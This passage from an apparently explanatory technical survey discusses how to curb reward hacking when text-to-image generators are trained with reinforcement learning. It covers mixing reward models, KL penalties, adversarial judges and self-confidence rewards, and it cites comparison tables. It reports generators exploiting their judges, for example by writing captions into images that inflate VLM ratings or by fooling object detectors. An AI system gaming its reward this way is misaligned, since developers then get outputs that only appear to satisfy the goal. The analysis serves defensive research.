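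Training gave a similar result. Gemini 3 Flash, which was not a training judge, compared 1,000 pairs of pictures from two runs on Stable Diffusion. Normalising first won overall by 51.3% to 48.7%, but the plain sum won on faithfulness to the prompt by 57.2% to 42.8%. The faithfulness figures are rougher, because Ban, Xie and colleagues extracted them from the judge's written explanations by keyword and couldn't classify 30–40% of them. Still, they don't support the idea that normalising first improves faithfulness. A developer who cares most about correct counts might prefer the plain sum, or a larger weight for the checklist.

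The combined reward also passed a test with human judges. People chose between pictures from the combined run and pictures from other versions of the generator, without seeing the model's verdict:

| Combined run against | Wins according to people | Wins according to Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 55.9% | 60.9% |
| PickScore alone | 56.2% | 59.8% |
| HPSv3 alone | 63.0% | 77.3% |
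| ImageReward alone | 95.5% | 77.5% |
| Four preference-type rewards together | 70.2% | 71.7% |

This is the strongest evaluation of any repair in this section, although the advantage over the original generator is modest. People chose which picture was better overall, so their votes don't show whether the checklist judge marked more wrong details as correct by the end of training.

The last row shows that the number of rewards matters less than how they differ. The four-reward run combined PickScore, HPSv3, ImageReward and UnifiedReward-2.0, and Gemini 3 Flash preferred its images to the original generator's in only 38.2% of comparisons. On FLUX.1-dev, the same mixture was about level with the original (51.0%). Ban, Xie and colleagues conclude that adding these reward models together amplifies their shared aesthetic bias.

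Combining different rewards doesn't cancel an exploit that none of them penalizes. A preference model may not score an image lower for a half-hidden giraffe, so the detector's mistake would still determine the advantage. Captions written in the image could be worse, since Hwang and colleagues found that they raised the ratings from all eight VLMs tested.

Extra rewards also compete with the original one. Ping and colleagues normalised each reward separately, then combined CLIP, PickScore and HPSv2 with GenEval 2 at equal weights. The table shows the GenEval 2 scores at the end of training.

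| Method | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, one reward | Same, four rewards | FLUX.2 [klein], one reward | Same, four rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | 56.6 | 39.9 | 84.5 | 46.8 |
| GRPO-Guard | 85.8 | 47.8 | 82.8 | 49.0 |
| Flow-DPPO | 78.9 | 48.1 | 85.1 | 57.7 |

Adding the three rewards led to a drop of 17 to 38 points. With equal weights, the compositional reward supplies only a quarter of the total, and the other three all rely on CLIP or models fine-tuned from it, which are poor at matching attributes to objects. The four-reward runs scored much higher on HPSv2 and PickScore, but these were now training rewards, so they were no longer independent checks.

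The drop in the GenEval 2 score could mean that the generator learned less about counts and positions, or that the extra rewards kept it from exploiting the GenEval 2 judge. Human labels for a few hundred pictures from each run would show which effect is larger.

The KL penalty for moving away from the original generator can also help. In a four-reward run on FLUX.2, Ping and colleagues found that a small penalty ($\beta = 0.001$) held back early hacking of PickScore and HPSv2. The final GenEval 2 score was higher than without the penalty, and no other reward ended lower.

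### Changing the judge during training

All these methods keep the judge fixed, so an exploit that works at step 500 still works at step 2,000. An adversarial reward instead trains the judge against the generator, as *The Image as Its Own Reward* does with its DINO-based judge. In its basic form, adversarial training alternates between training the judge to tell reference pictures from the generator's latest pictures and training the generator to make pictures that the judge classifies as references.

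In theory, the best possible judge of this kind gives a picture $x$ the score

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x) + p_{\text{gen}}(x)}$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ and $p_{\text{gen}}$ are the picture's probabilities among references and among generated pictures. Suppose captions appear in 1% of the references and the generator has started to put them in 20% of its pictures. A judge that looks only at captions would give captioned pictures a score of about 0.05 and the others 0.55, so captions would stop paying. Once they are down to 1% of the generator's pictures, both kinds score 0.5 and the pressure ends.

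This can correct an error that no developer has noticed, as long as the exploit makes the pictures look different from the references. It should work well against stripes, noise and unwanted lettering, but less well against wrong counts. A good photograph of two apples looks like a reference picture even if the prompt asked for three, and a judge that is also given the prompt still has to be able to count, like any other judge. The generator may also copy whatever style the references share. The method needs reference pictures, whereas detector and question-answering rewards need only prompts.

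A self-confidence reward uses the generator's own confidence in a picture as the score, so it needs no separate judge. One way to measure this confidence would be to add noise to a finished picture and see how accurately the generator removes it when given the prompt. A caption that fools a VLM would then have no special advantage, but the reward would be subject to the generator's errors instead of the judge's. Plain backgrounds are probably easier to restore than busy ones, so the reward could favour empty scenes. It could also reinforce wrong counts, since a generator that usually draws four to nine objects regardless of the number in the prompt may be just as confident when the count is wrong.
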